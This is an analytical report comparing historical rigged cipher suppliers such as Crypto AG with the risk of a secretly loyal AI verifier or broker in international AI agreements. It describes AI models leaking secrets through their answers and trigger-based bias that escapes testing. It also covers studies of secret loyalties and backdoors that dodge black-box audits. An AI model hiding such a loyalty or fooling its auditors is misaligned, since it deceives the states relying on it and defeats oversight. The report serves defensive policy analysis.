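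In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had been collecting intelligence for its own use as well. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post described the method that March. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories and sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. American technicians had hidden antennas in the relay equipment to pick up the Iraqi military's microwave communications. According to Gellman, this had gone on for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

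The cameras could work as intended while this happened. Even if Iraq had checked every picture and inspection report and found them accurate, it would still have been giving its military communications to an enemy. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included Saddam Hussein's security forces, so critics suspected that the two countries had used intelligence gathered under UN cover to help choose them.

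Gellman relied largely on unnamed officials, and the US government maintained publicly that its help had supported the inspections. Years earlier, Iraq had accused American inspectors of spying, and it expelled them in November 1997. Few governments gave the accusation much weight, because Iraq was also obstructing inspections and had an obvious motive to make it up.

UNSCOM's inspectors left shortly before the bombing and never went back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. UNSCOM's inspectors had already depended on American technology and the people who installed it, so the United States didn't need to buy the commission or corrupt its leaders.

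### Suspicions without public proof

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, is the best-known current suspect. In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the interfaces that manufacturers build for police wiretaps. The officials published no technical evidence, and Huawei denied the claim. British inspectors found serious faults in Huawei's software but attributed them to poor engineering. The faults could still be deliberate, since Crypto AG's owners planned to pass off the weaknesses they built in as errors.

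Documents that Snowden leaked show that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network, partly to look for ties to the Chinese military and partly to learn how to exploit equipment that Huawei sold abroad. A country that bought Huawei equipment to avoid American surveillance could have been exposed to it anyway.

The claims against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, are more specific. In October 2017 American newspapers reported that Israeli spies had hacked into Kaspersky's network and seen Russian hackers use its software to search customers' computers for American secrets. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had copied NSA hacking tools from a computer in the United States, but said that the program had detected them as malware, as it was meant to, and that the company then deleted them. The reported searches could mean that Kaspersky helped the hackers, or that they used the company's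 access without its consent. The United States banned the software from federal agencies in 2017 and from general sale in 2024.

China has raised the same suspicion about an American supplier. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 contained one. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The proposed American law gave China reason to worry about future chips, but it was weak evidence about a chip already on sale. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, just as American officials had commercial and strategic reasons to oppose Huawei.

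A government doesn't need proof to turn down a supplier, because even a modest risk can be too high for a telephone network. But these three cases don't belong with Omnisec or ANOM, and a count that included them would partly measure how much rival states distrust each other.

### Why the known cases give no rate

The confirmed cases became public in different ways, and the time this took varied widely:

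| Case | In use from | Public from | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG's ownership | 1970 | 2020 | Leaked histories |
| TEA1 | Mid-1990s | 2023 | Researchers took apart a radio |
| GEA-1 | Late 1990s | 2021 | Researchers obtained the specification |
| UNSCOM | About 1996 | 1999 | Officials talked to journalists |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2007 | Researchers read the published standard |
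| ANOM | 2018 | 2021 | The FBI announced it |
| Hezbollah's pagers | 2024 | 2024 | Mossad set them off |

Dual_EC_DRBG aroused public suspicion within about a year because anyone could read the specification, although proof of the NSA's role took much longer. The two secret algorithms went unexposed for over twenty years. None of these cases became public through a customer's own testing. Customers sometimes find a weakness, as the Swiss authorities did in their Omnisec devices, but they usually have reasons to keep quiet.

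The number of known cases doesn't show whether secret control is common or rare, because nobody knows what share of rigged suppliers is eventually exposed. Suppose there are 100 suppliers of some sensitive technology and the public knows that 10 were rigged. The true share is 10 percent if every rigged supplier is exposed, 20 percent if half are, and 100 percent if one in ten is.

The total number of suppliers is also uncertain. Historians write about Crypto AG because it was corrupt, but an honest company that sells sound machines for forty years and then closes does not produce a scandal, a leaked history or a parliamentary inquiry. A company with a clean reputation might also have hidden its dishonesty well, as Omnisec did until 2020.

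The list is also skewed towards operations that have ended, left documents behind, or had owners who gained something by announcing them. "We've already moved on to the next thing," one of the former Mossad agents told CBS. He wanted Hezbollah to feel vulnerable, so he had reason to say this whether or not it was true. The CIA reportedly bought two other European cipher companies after the BND left Crypto AG, but Crypto Museum's account does not name them.

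To estimate how often suppliers secretly serve one side, investigators would have to choose firms at random, including ones nobody suspects, and examine their owners, their products and the relevant intelligence files. The Swiss parliamentary delegation had that kind of access for one company, Crypto AG, fifty years after its sale.

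## Does the case carry over to an AI verifier or broker?

The risk carries over, and an AI system adds another. Crypto AG's machines exposed what customers entrusted to them, and a secretly controlled AI system could do the same. Unlike a cipher machine, which makes no judgments, it could also favour one side when judging whether rival states are keeping an agreement or proposing terms between them.

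### What a neutral party might supply

Suppose two rival governments agree not to release powerful AI models widely until someone has tested them for danger. Each fears that the other will cheat, and neither wants to show the other its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes how an inspecting body could check that both governments follow such a rule.

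Each side would declare its large clusters of AI chips and the models, data and code it ran on them. The inspecting body would then have to establish that the chips did the declared work and nothing else on a large scale, that this work followed the rules, and that neither side was hiding other clusters. Its evidence could come from security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

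Someone or something then has to examine records that the inspected side wants to keep secret. Fixed software tests are hard to write well enough in advance. Human inspectors can follow up a suspicious finding, but they remember what they have seen. An AI agent could also follow up, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that it is unclear when such agents will be reliable enough. An AI verifier might read months of confidential data-centre records and tell the other side only "compliant" or "not compliant".

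In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) at Google and Google DeepMind propose a design that could serve for an AI broker. In this design, the parties agree on a model, the exact instructions it will receive, what each side may submit and what answers the model may give. After the model has answered, the operators reset it so that it retains nothing. In one example, research groups that fear they are working on the same problem each submit a private list of projects, and the system reports only whether they are competing.

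The system becomes an AI broker if participants give it negotiating positions instead of lists of projects. For example, two governments might be bargaining over how many AI chips each may own. Each would tell the model the lowest limit it could accept and why, and the model would propose a number. The Google researchers do not discuss this diplomatic use, but they do discuss who would run the system and suggest, among other options, a neutral party that all the participants trust to be fair.

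Neither their paper nor the main text of Baker's mentions Crypto AG, so applying the company's history to these designs is this report's inference.

Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype, which they describe as the first system of this type, in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. It can answer questions about a private document, find what several private collections have in common, and search a private database. Their examples involve medical notes and flagged bank accounts, which are much simpler than the records of a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the verifier.

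### Would rival states use one?

The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. When their leaders ended a summit on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published in November by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not comprehensive rules for AI. None of these plans includes an AI verifier or broker.

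If the two countries reached an agreement that needed checking, they would probably send their own inspectors. An Uppsala University study of past treaties (2026) found that the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of bilateral cases. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about AI treaties, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did similar work in Utah.

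An agreement among many countries is more likely to use a neutral supplier, because the countries could not easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections. The Uppsala study adds that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Baker and colleagues think inspected states may also find it easier to trust a third party to act in good faith and not steal information. Crypto AG's customers placed this trust in a Swiss company, and the company's owners depended on that trust.

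Countries that inspect each other do not escape the problem entirely, because they may still need chips, sensors or models made by one side or a third party. Baker and colleagues expect distrust of chip suppliers to be especially serious between the United States and China.

### How an AI system could leak

Crypto AG's owners had to intercept a customer's telegram and break its encryption before they could read it. The host of an AI system may not need to do either. Models normally work on readable text, so the host's computers have to decrypt each side's records before the model can use them, and a host with ordinary access to those computers could copy all of them.

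Cryptographic methods can run a model on data that stay encrypted throughout, but they are very slow. According to Duddu and He, they reportedly take hundreds of seconds to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At 100 seconds per token, a 1,000-token report would take more than a day.

Duddu and He instead use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a chip that other software on the same computer cannot read. The chip also issues a signed statement, called an attestation, about the program inside. In simplified notation, the statement is

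σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The party requesting the statement chooses the nonce, a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The chip signs both with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the requesting party checks the signature with the matching public key.

If the fingerprint is right and the signature is genuine, the party knows which program will receive its data. But it has to trust the manufacturer, an assumption Duddu and He state openly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on cryptography and AI, points out that a spy agency and a manufacturer could together produce valid attestations for a system they secretly control. Even if they could not read the data inside a genuine system, they could connect a fake one that looked genuine, and governments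 would then send their secrets to it.

A manufacturer might well agree to this. When Motorola built hardware for Crypto AG, its chief executive knew that the CIA and the NSA were behind the designs. Attackers also may not need the manufacturer's help. Baker and colleagues cite a report by the chipmaker Intel that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD.

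The equipment that collects evidence could also leak information. Baker and colleagues warn that network taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, as the UN inspectors' relay equipment in Iraq reportedly did.

A disloyal model could also leak information through its answers, though strict limits on output would allow it to leak only a little. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The model could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 128 such answers, but it would have to choose each answer to match the key instead of the evidence, so about half would be wrong. If the model could add explanations in its own words, it could hide far more in them without making mistakes that the parties would notice.

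### How it could tilt its judgments

An AI verifier that favored one side could overlook that side's violations or accuse the other side too readily. An AI broker could keep proposing terms close to what one side secretly wanted. Limiting a model to yes or no answers does little to prevent this kind of bias, because a single false "compliant" may be all that one side needs.

A broker's bias would be harder to recognise than a verifier's. A verifier judges whether a state broke a rule, and the truth may come out later. But in the earlier example of a seller who will accept 60 and a buyer who will pay 100, a broker that always proposed 65 would favour the buyer, and the seller could not tell. Even someone who knew both limits could call 65 unfair only by some standard, such as splitting the difference, which the parties would need to agree on beforehand.

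Tilting also takes less organisation than leaking. Crypto AG's owners had to collect messages, decrypt them, prop up the company and make excuses to angry customers, all of which involved people and papers that could expose them. An AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to favour one party while appearing impartial, might need no further contact with whoever gave it that loyalty. But if its controllers' interests changed, they could not redirect it unless they could update it.

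Current designs address leaks more than favoritism. Duddu and He set six requirements for their system, including accuracy and confidentiality but not impartiality. A model that was slightly worse at reading one party's documents could still be accurate on average. Shumailov and colleagues argue that their approach requires less trust than an ordinary intermediary, because the parties rely on the system's design rather than on someone's promise to keep their secrets. That argument works better for secrecy than for fairness. They want the model to behave as all the parties expect, but they assume that someone has already checked it for backdoors.

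Honest mistakes would make a biased model harder to detect, as they did with Crypto AG. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. It was right only 35 percent of the time and recognised 14 percent of the correct solutions. Models have become much better since, but even a verifier that was wrong one time in ten would make enough errors to hide a modest bias.

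A verifier could also secretly help a cheating state by raising too many false alarms about both sides. A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a forum post about a US–China scheme, worried that AI inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade everyone to disregard them.

### What the parties could inspect

Compared with Crypto AG's customers, the users of an AI system would be worse off in several ways and better off in one:

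| | Crypto AG's machines | An AI verifier or broker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the secrets | The owners intercepted messages and broke the encryption | The host may have the records in readable form |
| Changes after an inspection | The company supplied new chips, boards or machines | The host can install an update remotely |
| Seeing the full design | An expert could follow each step of the algorithm | Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights |
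| Comparing copies | Customers often had different algorithms | The parties can check that their weights are identical and rerun a case |

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that jointly inspected code can protect secrets better than human inspectors can, because all the parties can check every byte of the code and prove that it does only what it should. It cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations.

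That is a good argument for the ordinary software around a model, but it does not extend to the weights. Two governments could compare the weights byte by byte and still not know whom the model would favour. Jürg Spörndli broke the HC-500 after examining how each step of its algorithm depended on the others, and no one can yet examine a large model that completely.

Every update raises the problem again, because an attestation would show that the program had changed but not whether the new version was fair. The parties could hardly forbid updates, since AI methods and chips will change during a long agreement. Egypt and Argentina both had reason to welcome the repairs Crypto AG offered them, but the NSA had designed those too.

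The parties' main advantage is that they can rerun a case. If each government has its own copy of the weights, it can feed in its own records and compare the answer with the one the host reported. The governments would first have to control for small differences between chips, which can change a model's output. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, a California institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, describes a related check on AI training, in which inspectors rerun some of a data centre's logged work on hardware that both sides trust.

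Rerunning a case would catch a host that had secretly swapped the model or altered its answers, but not a bias in the weights, because every copy would repeat it. Confidentiality also limits what a government can check. It can use its own records to show that the host reported a false accusation, but it may not see its rival's records, which it would need to tell whether the host was lenient towards that rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks without revealing the data. Such a centre could rerun both sides' cases, though the parties would still have to trust the model.

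### Evidence that a model can hide a loyalty

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues argued that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help those leaders carry out coups. Researchers have since built small models with such loyalties to test whether auditors can detect the loyalties.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained each of three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, on 60,237 invented conversations. The versions had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In some conversations, a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if the user acted on them, and the model encouraged the user to act. In similar conversations that lacked this condition or concerned a different politician, the model refused.

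In new conversations that met the condition, the trained models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations that did not meet the condition, and at most once in 100 that were about another politician. On ordinary requests, they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by giving the models prompts, without looking at their internal workings. They used five techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. Each technique had ten prompts, which they ran three times. The results depended on what the auditor knew:

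| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, by technique and model |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| The condition that activated the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favoured | 0–17% |

Petri, an automated auditing program that holds longer conversations, also failed to reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals in the first three situations. The auditors of an AI verifier would have a better starting point, because the parties to the agreement and their allies are the obvious suspects. But even when Lamerton and Roger's auditor knew the name, most attempts found nothing.

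The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI verifiers. The models were small, and they encouraged political violence, which is very different from misjudging a data centre's records. A state choosing a verifier might also insist on seeing the weights and the training data. Lamerton and Roger found that another AI model could pick out the harmful conversations even when they were a small part of the training data, though less precisely as that part shrank. For this check to work, the parties would have to know that the supplier had handed over all the data.

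Access to a model's internal workings also helps auditors find hidden objectives. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that analyse a model's internals could recover the objectives, while asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. An audit that only asks the model questions resembles the statistical tests that Crypto AG's machines passed, because both examine the output and not the process that produces it.

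The supplier of a disloyal model might not know about the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger also report Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data are enough to put a backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive later safety training. These backdoors were simpler than the loyalty because they linked a fixed trigger to a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger could install one of this kind with fewer than 1,000 examples, but the loyalty took much longer to train.

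The CIA and the BND needed Hagelin's cooperation, and later ownership of his company, to weaken its machines. Someone who managed to plant a loyalty in an AI model by poisoning its training data could corrupt it even if the supplier were honest and independent. Proof that nobody secretly owned the supplier would therefore not be enough to show that the model was neutral.

### How long a biased verifier could go unnoticed

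Suppose an AI verifier catches 90 percent of one side's violations and 70 percent of the other's. The parties suspect that something is wrong, so they plant test violations, invented records that look like those of a state breaking the rules. A common standard for such a test is that it should wrongly report a difference at most 5 percent of the time and should detect a real difference of this size at least 80 percent of the time. The number of planted violations needed on each side is then approximately

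n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.8. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The top of the fraction works out at 2.46 and the bottom at 0.04, so the parties need about 62 planted violations on each side. On average, the verifier would catch about 56 of one side's and 43 of the other's.

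The parties would learn little from a much smaller test. With ten planted violations on each side, a typical result would be nine catches against seven. If a fair verifier missed four of the 20, chance alone would split the misses three to one or more unevenly 58 percent of the time. Detecting a subtler bias would take a much larger test. To distinguish a 90 percent catch rate from an 85 percent one, the parties would have to plant 686 violations on each side.

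The parties could instead wait for real violations. If each side committed ten a year, it would take about six years to reach 62. Even then, they could count only violations they had discovered without the verifier, because its reports would omit any it missed.

Arms-control agreements usually allow far fewer checks. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations, in which Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. At those rates, 62 inspections would take 9 to 21 years.

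These calculations also assume that the verifier is biased all the time. It could instead treat both sides equally until it met a trigger, such as a particular phrase or an unusual combination of file names, and only then overlook a violation. A verifier like this would pass 62 tests on each side, or 686, as long as none of them contained the trigger.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, opens with a fictional example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives alter an AI coding system so that it writes subtle security flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as the way American programmers write comments. The system's developer takes nine months to find out.

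A trigger based on nationality would be comparatively easy to find in an AI verifier, because realistic tests would contain the same signs of nationality. A secret phrase would be much harder. If only the favoured side knew the phrase, it could add the phrase to its records on the few occasions when it had a serious violation to hide, and the verifier would judge that side fairly the rest of the time.

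## Which checks would have exposed Crypto AG, and would they work on an AI verifier?

Most of Crypto AG's customers could test their machines only from the outside, which revealed little. They could also have demanded, for example, the names of the company's owners or a say over repairs. None of these checks would certainly have exposed the firm, but some would have made the rigging much harder to hide. Most of these checks work better on the chips, sensors and ordinary software around an AI verifier than on the model that reaches the verdict.

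### Disclosure of the true owners

A government could have refused to buy from any company that would not prove who owned it. Crypto AG could not have passed this check honestly, because its bearer shares and Liechtenstein layers existed to hide its owners. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, when the Swiss federal police tried to identify them in 1994, they questioned Hans Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. The police traced the ownership only as far as what their chief called a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. The justice ministry pressed a member of the company's board for help, but the owners were still unidentified in the final report of May 1995.

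Without solving this puzzle, a customer could have treated the company's silence as a reason to buy elsewhere, but it would have had to ask other suppliers the same question. Crypto Museum reports, for example, that Mils Elektronik changed hands in the late 1970s through a Liechtenstein law firm and a similar set of entities.

An honest disclosure of ownership can also miss the person who develops the algorithms. Klaus Peter Timmann did own TeleSecurity Timmann, a small German maker of encryption devices. The BND asked him to make his algorithms breakable, and he agreed at once. But the BND considered him unpredictable, so it also planted one of its own engineers in the firm, and that engineer developed the algorithms for several years.

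For an AI verifier, the parties would need to know who supplied the training data, the chips and the data centre, and which staff were on loan from a government, as well as the shareholders' names. Even a complete list would not include an outsider who had slipped poisoned documents into the training data.

### Published algorithms

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained a description of it, so that only the key had to be secret. Crypto AG's customers instead accepted secret algorithms that outside mathematicians could not examine, and many had their own private variant.

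Publication would have helped little in 1970, when few people outside the intelligence services studied ciphers. It could have helped more a few years later, judging by the history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government published the proposed cipher in 1975, after the NSA had influenced its design. Critics soon objected that the 56-bit key was too short, and in 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Some also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables. Outside researchers didn't work out until about 1990 that the tables strengthened the cipher against a type of attack that the designers had kept secret.

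NIST opened a competition in 1997 to choose the successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Fifteen designs qualified, and the competitors had good reason to break each other's designs. Cryptographers found a serious flaw in one entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher.

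A published cipher also lets customers check the machine itself. If an embassy enciphers its telegrams on the machine and the ministry deciphers them with a program someone else wrote from the published description, the telegrams will come out as gibberish if the machine secretly uses a different algorithm. This check would have exposed rigged keystreams, but not a machine that leaked its key in some other part of the signal.

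The parties to an AI agreement could likewise publish the verifier's weights, training data and instructions, and pay researchers from rival countries to look for bias. But Kerckhoffs's argument relies on a key that stays secret when everything else is public, and a model has no such key. A state that wanted to cheat could test disguises for a violation on its own copy until one passed. If the verifier detects 90 percent of disguises and the attempts are independent, the cheater has a 65 percent chance of finding one that works within ten attempts, and about a 90 percent chance within 22. The parties could keep some of the verifier's tests secret, but then they would have to trust whoever wrote those tests.

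### The buyer's own experts

Yugoslavia's experts showed that a customer could find a planted weakness, and the Swiss found several in machines they had bought. Other customers noticed only obvious problems. The Italian army ordered 280 H-460s when the machine came out in 1970 and returned all of the first 82 because of technical faults, but Italy did not discover the weak algorithm until around 1976.

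The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation writes that the ability to test encryption machines is inseparable from the ability to exploit their weaknesses. This makes it risky to rely on another customer's experts. A state that could find the flaw could also exploit it, as Argentina wanted to and Switzerland did, so it had a reason to keep the flaw secret.

The same could happen with an AI verifier. A government's researchers might discover the phrase that makes the model overlook a violation, and their superiors might decide to keep it secret and use it later. Joint teams would help, since a researcher who finds the phrase while working alongside the other side's researchers cannot hide it from them. But joint teams would still lack a method for examining a large model completely.

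### Inspecting the supplier: Huawei and Kaspersky

Britain has given its experts much better access to Huawei, a foreign supplier, than Crypto AG's customers ever had to Crypto AG. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, has examined Huawei's products, including their source code (the programs as programmers wrote them). The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) shows that the centre belongs to a Huawei subsidiary. A board led by a senior GCHQ official supervises its work. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and had no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

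The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* (2018) offered "only limited assurance".

One reason was that the inspectors could not routinely show that the software in British networks came from the source code they had read. According to the board's explanation, quoted by the trade website Commsrisk, the authorities wanted "repeatable builds". With these, anyone who builds the program from the same source code gets an identical copy, which they can compare with the installed one. Without them, the networks might have been running a different program from the one the inspectors studied. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report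 identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the inspectors also found that Huawei did not properly control security-critical software from other companies.

In its 2019 report, the board described further serious defects and, according to Li and Soo in the South China Morning Post, ruled out Chinese state interference as their cause. Converge Digest reports that in its 2020 report the board discussed a flaw of "national significance" and expressed no confidence yet in Huawei's repair programme.

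In July 2020 Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered its removal by the end of 2027. The government's stated reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, which the centre that inspected its equipment might not be able to check. A decade of inspection had revealed far more about Huawei's engineering than any customer learned about Crypto AG's. But it did not prove that the equipment had no backdoor, and the sanctions made some of that work obsolete.

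Kaspersky responded to American suspicions in a similar way. In 2018 it opened its first "transparency centre" in Zurich, citing Swiss neutrality among its reasons, and it later opened more than ten others. Government and business customers can review source code and updates there, and check that the code produces the released program. No visitor is known to have reported a backdoor. The United States still banned sales of the software in 2024. It argued that Moscow could put legal pressure on the company and that the software's deep access to customers' computers would let it install something harmful at any time, a risk that reviewing the current code does not rule out.

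An evaluation centre for an AI verifier could easily confirm that the running weights are the ones it examined, but checking that those weights came from the stated training data would be much harder. The equivalent of recompiling source code is retraining the model from its data, which could cost as much as the original training. Small differences between chips would probably also produce different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

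### Units picked at random

Comparing several customers' machines would have revealed that Crypto AG sold different versions of the same model. The Swiss police came close to discovering this in 1994, when they received hints that the company's encryption had two levels of quality. Customers could also have tried to buy a second machine under another name. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, intelligence services from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were trying to get Crypto AG machines through third parties in 1988.

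In arms control, inspectors choose equipment at random so that the inspected state cannot prepare a special unit for them. Suppose the state supplies ten sensors, and the inspectors install one and take three others home to pull apart. If the state has rigged two of the ten, it has a 13 percent chance that the inspectors install a rigged sensor and take home only sound ones. Rigging more or fewer lowers that chance. With two rigged, the state also runs a 53 percent risk that at least one of them ends up in the inspectors' laboratory.

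These odds assume that the inspectors recognise a rigged sensor when they take it apart. The method is useful for the chips and sensors around an AI verifier, but not for the weights, because a bias in the weights is in every copy, as if all ten sensors had the same flaw.

### Control of updates

Customers let Crypto AG supply its own repairs, and the owners used these to replace one algorithm they could break with another. An independent review of each repair would have slowed the owners down but not necessarily stopped them, since few people could have recognised the weakness in Widman's 1981 algorithm.

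Updates were also a problem for the owners. According to Crypto Museum, NSA representatives who visited the factory in August 1970 noticed that the engineers made changes for almost any customer who asked, and realised that the company would be hard to control. A customer who happened to receive a secure repair, as Syria did, would have been wise to refuse any later replacement.

The hardware that runs an AI verifier could be set up to load a new version only after both governments have signed its fingerprint. Before signing, they could run the old and new versions on the same past cases and investigate every verdict that changed. However, either side could then block a repair, including one that closed a loophole it was using. The agreement would have to state what happens during such a dispute, for example that human inspectors take over. Comparing the versions on past cases would also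 miss a bias that appears only after a secret trigger.

### Several independent suppliers

Buying from two companies helps only if different people control them. Crypto Museum lists 18 companies named in the leaked CIA and BND papers. Western intelligence services owned or influenced 16 of them at some point, including Siemens, Philips and Rohde & Schwarz. The two exceptions were Gretag and the Australian firm RanData. A customer who picked two companies at random from this list would have had a 78 percent chance of picking two of those 16. The true share of compromised companies was probably lower, because the services had more reason to write about companies they worked with.

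The list was the result of deliberate effort. According to BND sources, officers visited new manufacturers and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for machines whose traffic they could read. In 1987 Crypto AG's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, was about to enter a joint venture with RanData when the CIA discovered that Australian intelligence did not control RanData and ordered him to cancel the deal.

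A customer could have done better with suppliers from opposing camps. A cipher machine adds a keystream to the message, and a second machine can add another:

c = m + k₁ + k₂ (mod 26),

where m is a letter of the message, k₁ and k₂ are the keystream numbers from the two machines, and c is the enciphered letter. Suppose k₁ comes from a Swiss machine that only the NSA can break, k₂ comes from a Soviet machine that only the KGB can break, and the two keys are unrelated. Even if the NSA worked out k₁ and subtracted it, k₂ would still hide the message, and the KGB would have the same problem in reverse. To read anything, the two services would have to cooperate. The customer would pay for this with two sets of machines and keys and twice the work for its clerks.

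This method cannot keep records secret from an AI verifier, because each model has to read them. But models from rival suppliers can check each other's verdicts. Suppose each of two governments supplies a model that secretly favours it. If a violation counts only when both models report it, either model can block a finding against its own government. If one report is enough, neither model can hide a violation alone, but either can report a false one. The parties would therefore do best to have people from both sides examine the evidence whenever the models disagree. If the models were trained on much of the same public text, one set of poisoned documents could also affect both.

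### Insiders and the host state

Peter Frutiger told the Swiss police the truth in 1977, without result. Better legal protection might have encouraged other engineers to come forward, but most of the staff had little to report. Of the people the police questioned in 1994, only two could describe alleged manipulation, and the rest knew of it only as a rumour. The engineers could at least have said that managers kept replacing strong algorithms with weaker ones. A customer who heard this from several engineers would have learned of a pattern that no single government could see on its own.

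For that to happen, the engineers would have had to reach the customers. Frutiger went to the authorities of the host state, whose intelligence service later joined in reading the messages. Employees who work on an AI verifier should be able to report to a body that includes every party to the agreement. That body would need to examine their claims carefully, because a cheating state could send a false informant to discredit an honest verifier. Employees also couldn't report a secret loyalty that an outsider had planted, because they wouldn't know about it.

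Oversight by the host state failed for a similar reason: the Swiss intelligence service hid what it knew from the police. The rivals in an AI agreement could place their own inspectors at the host's site instead of relying on its regulators. They could also ask the host to repeal any legal exception, like the one in Swiss law, that permits secret operations against other states if the host's own intelligence service takes part. A host that secretly broke this promise would be hard to catch, but its officials would be committing a crime.

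### Shared control

According to Crypto Museum, Widman thought joint ownership had kept the CIA and the BND "honest", and after the BND left, he wondered which customers would get readable machines and which would get secure ones.

He had some grounds for this, since the BND had argued for selling secure machines to allies. But joint ownership gave the Germans little power over their partner. The sale of the weakened Aroflex to Türkiye went ahead despite the BND's objections, and the BND lost access to Turkish diplomatic messages as a result. One BND officer claimed that after the agency left Crypto AG, the Germans would have been blind without help from Swedish intelligence.

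Neither of Crypto AG's secret owners, the CIA and the German BND, had a reason to warn a customer, because both wanted to read the customers' messages. Shared control protects a customer only if one of the controllers would lose something when the other betrays that customer. Suppose the NSA and the KGB had run Crypto AG together, each with full access to the designs and a veto over changes. Each would have objected to a weakness that exposed its own country's allies.

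Two rivals sharing control of Crypto AG might still have agreed to expose a country that neither cared to protect. Until the mid-1980s, Türkiye's diplomats used a one-time-tape system incorrectly, and intelligence services from both blocs read their messages. If the United States and China jointly controlled an AI verifier for an agreement among a hundred countries, they might keep it fair to each other but use it to spy on the other 98. Shared control therefore suits an agreement between two rivals better than one with many members, unless some of the other members also hold a veto.

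### Equipment that both sides approve

Inspecting a nuclear warhead poses much the same problem as inspecting an AI data centre, and arms-control experts have been working on joint equipment for it for decades. The inspectors want proof that a sealed container holds a real weapon. The host cannot let them see a measurement that would reveal the weapon's design, and it fears that their equipment might record too much. If the host supplies the equipment instead, the inspectors fear that it will report a real weapon whatever the container holds.

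The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes in the secret measurement and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* states that before such a device is used, both the inspecting and host parties must approve it as matching an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information, and limited to the agreed tasks.

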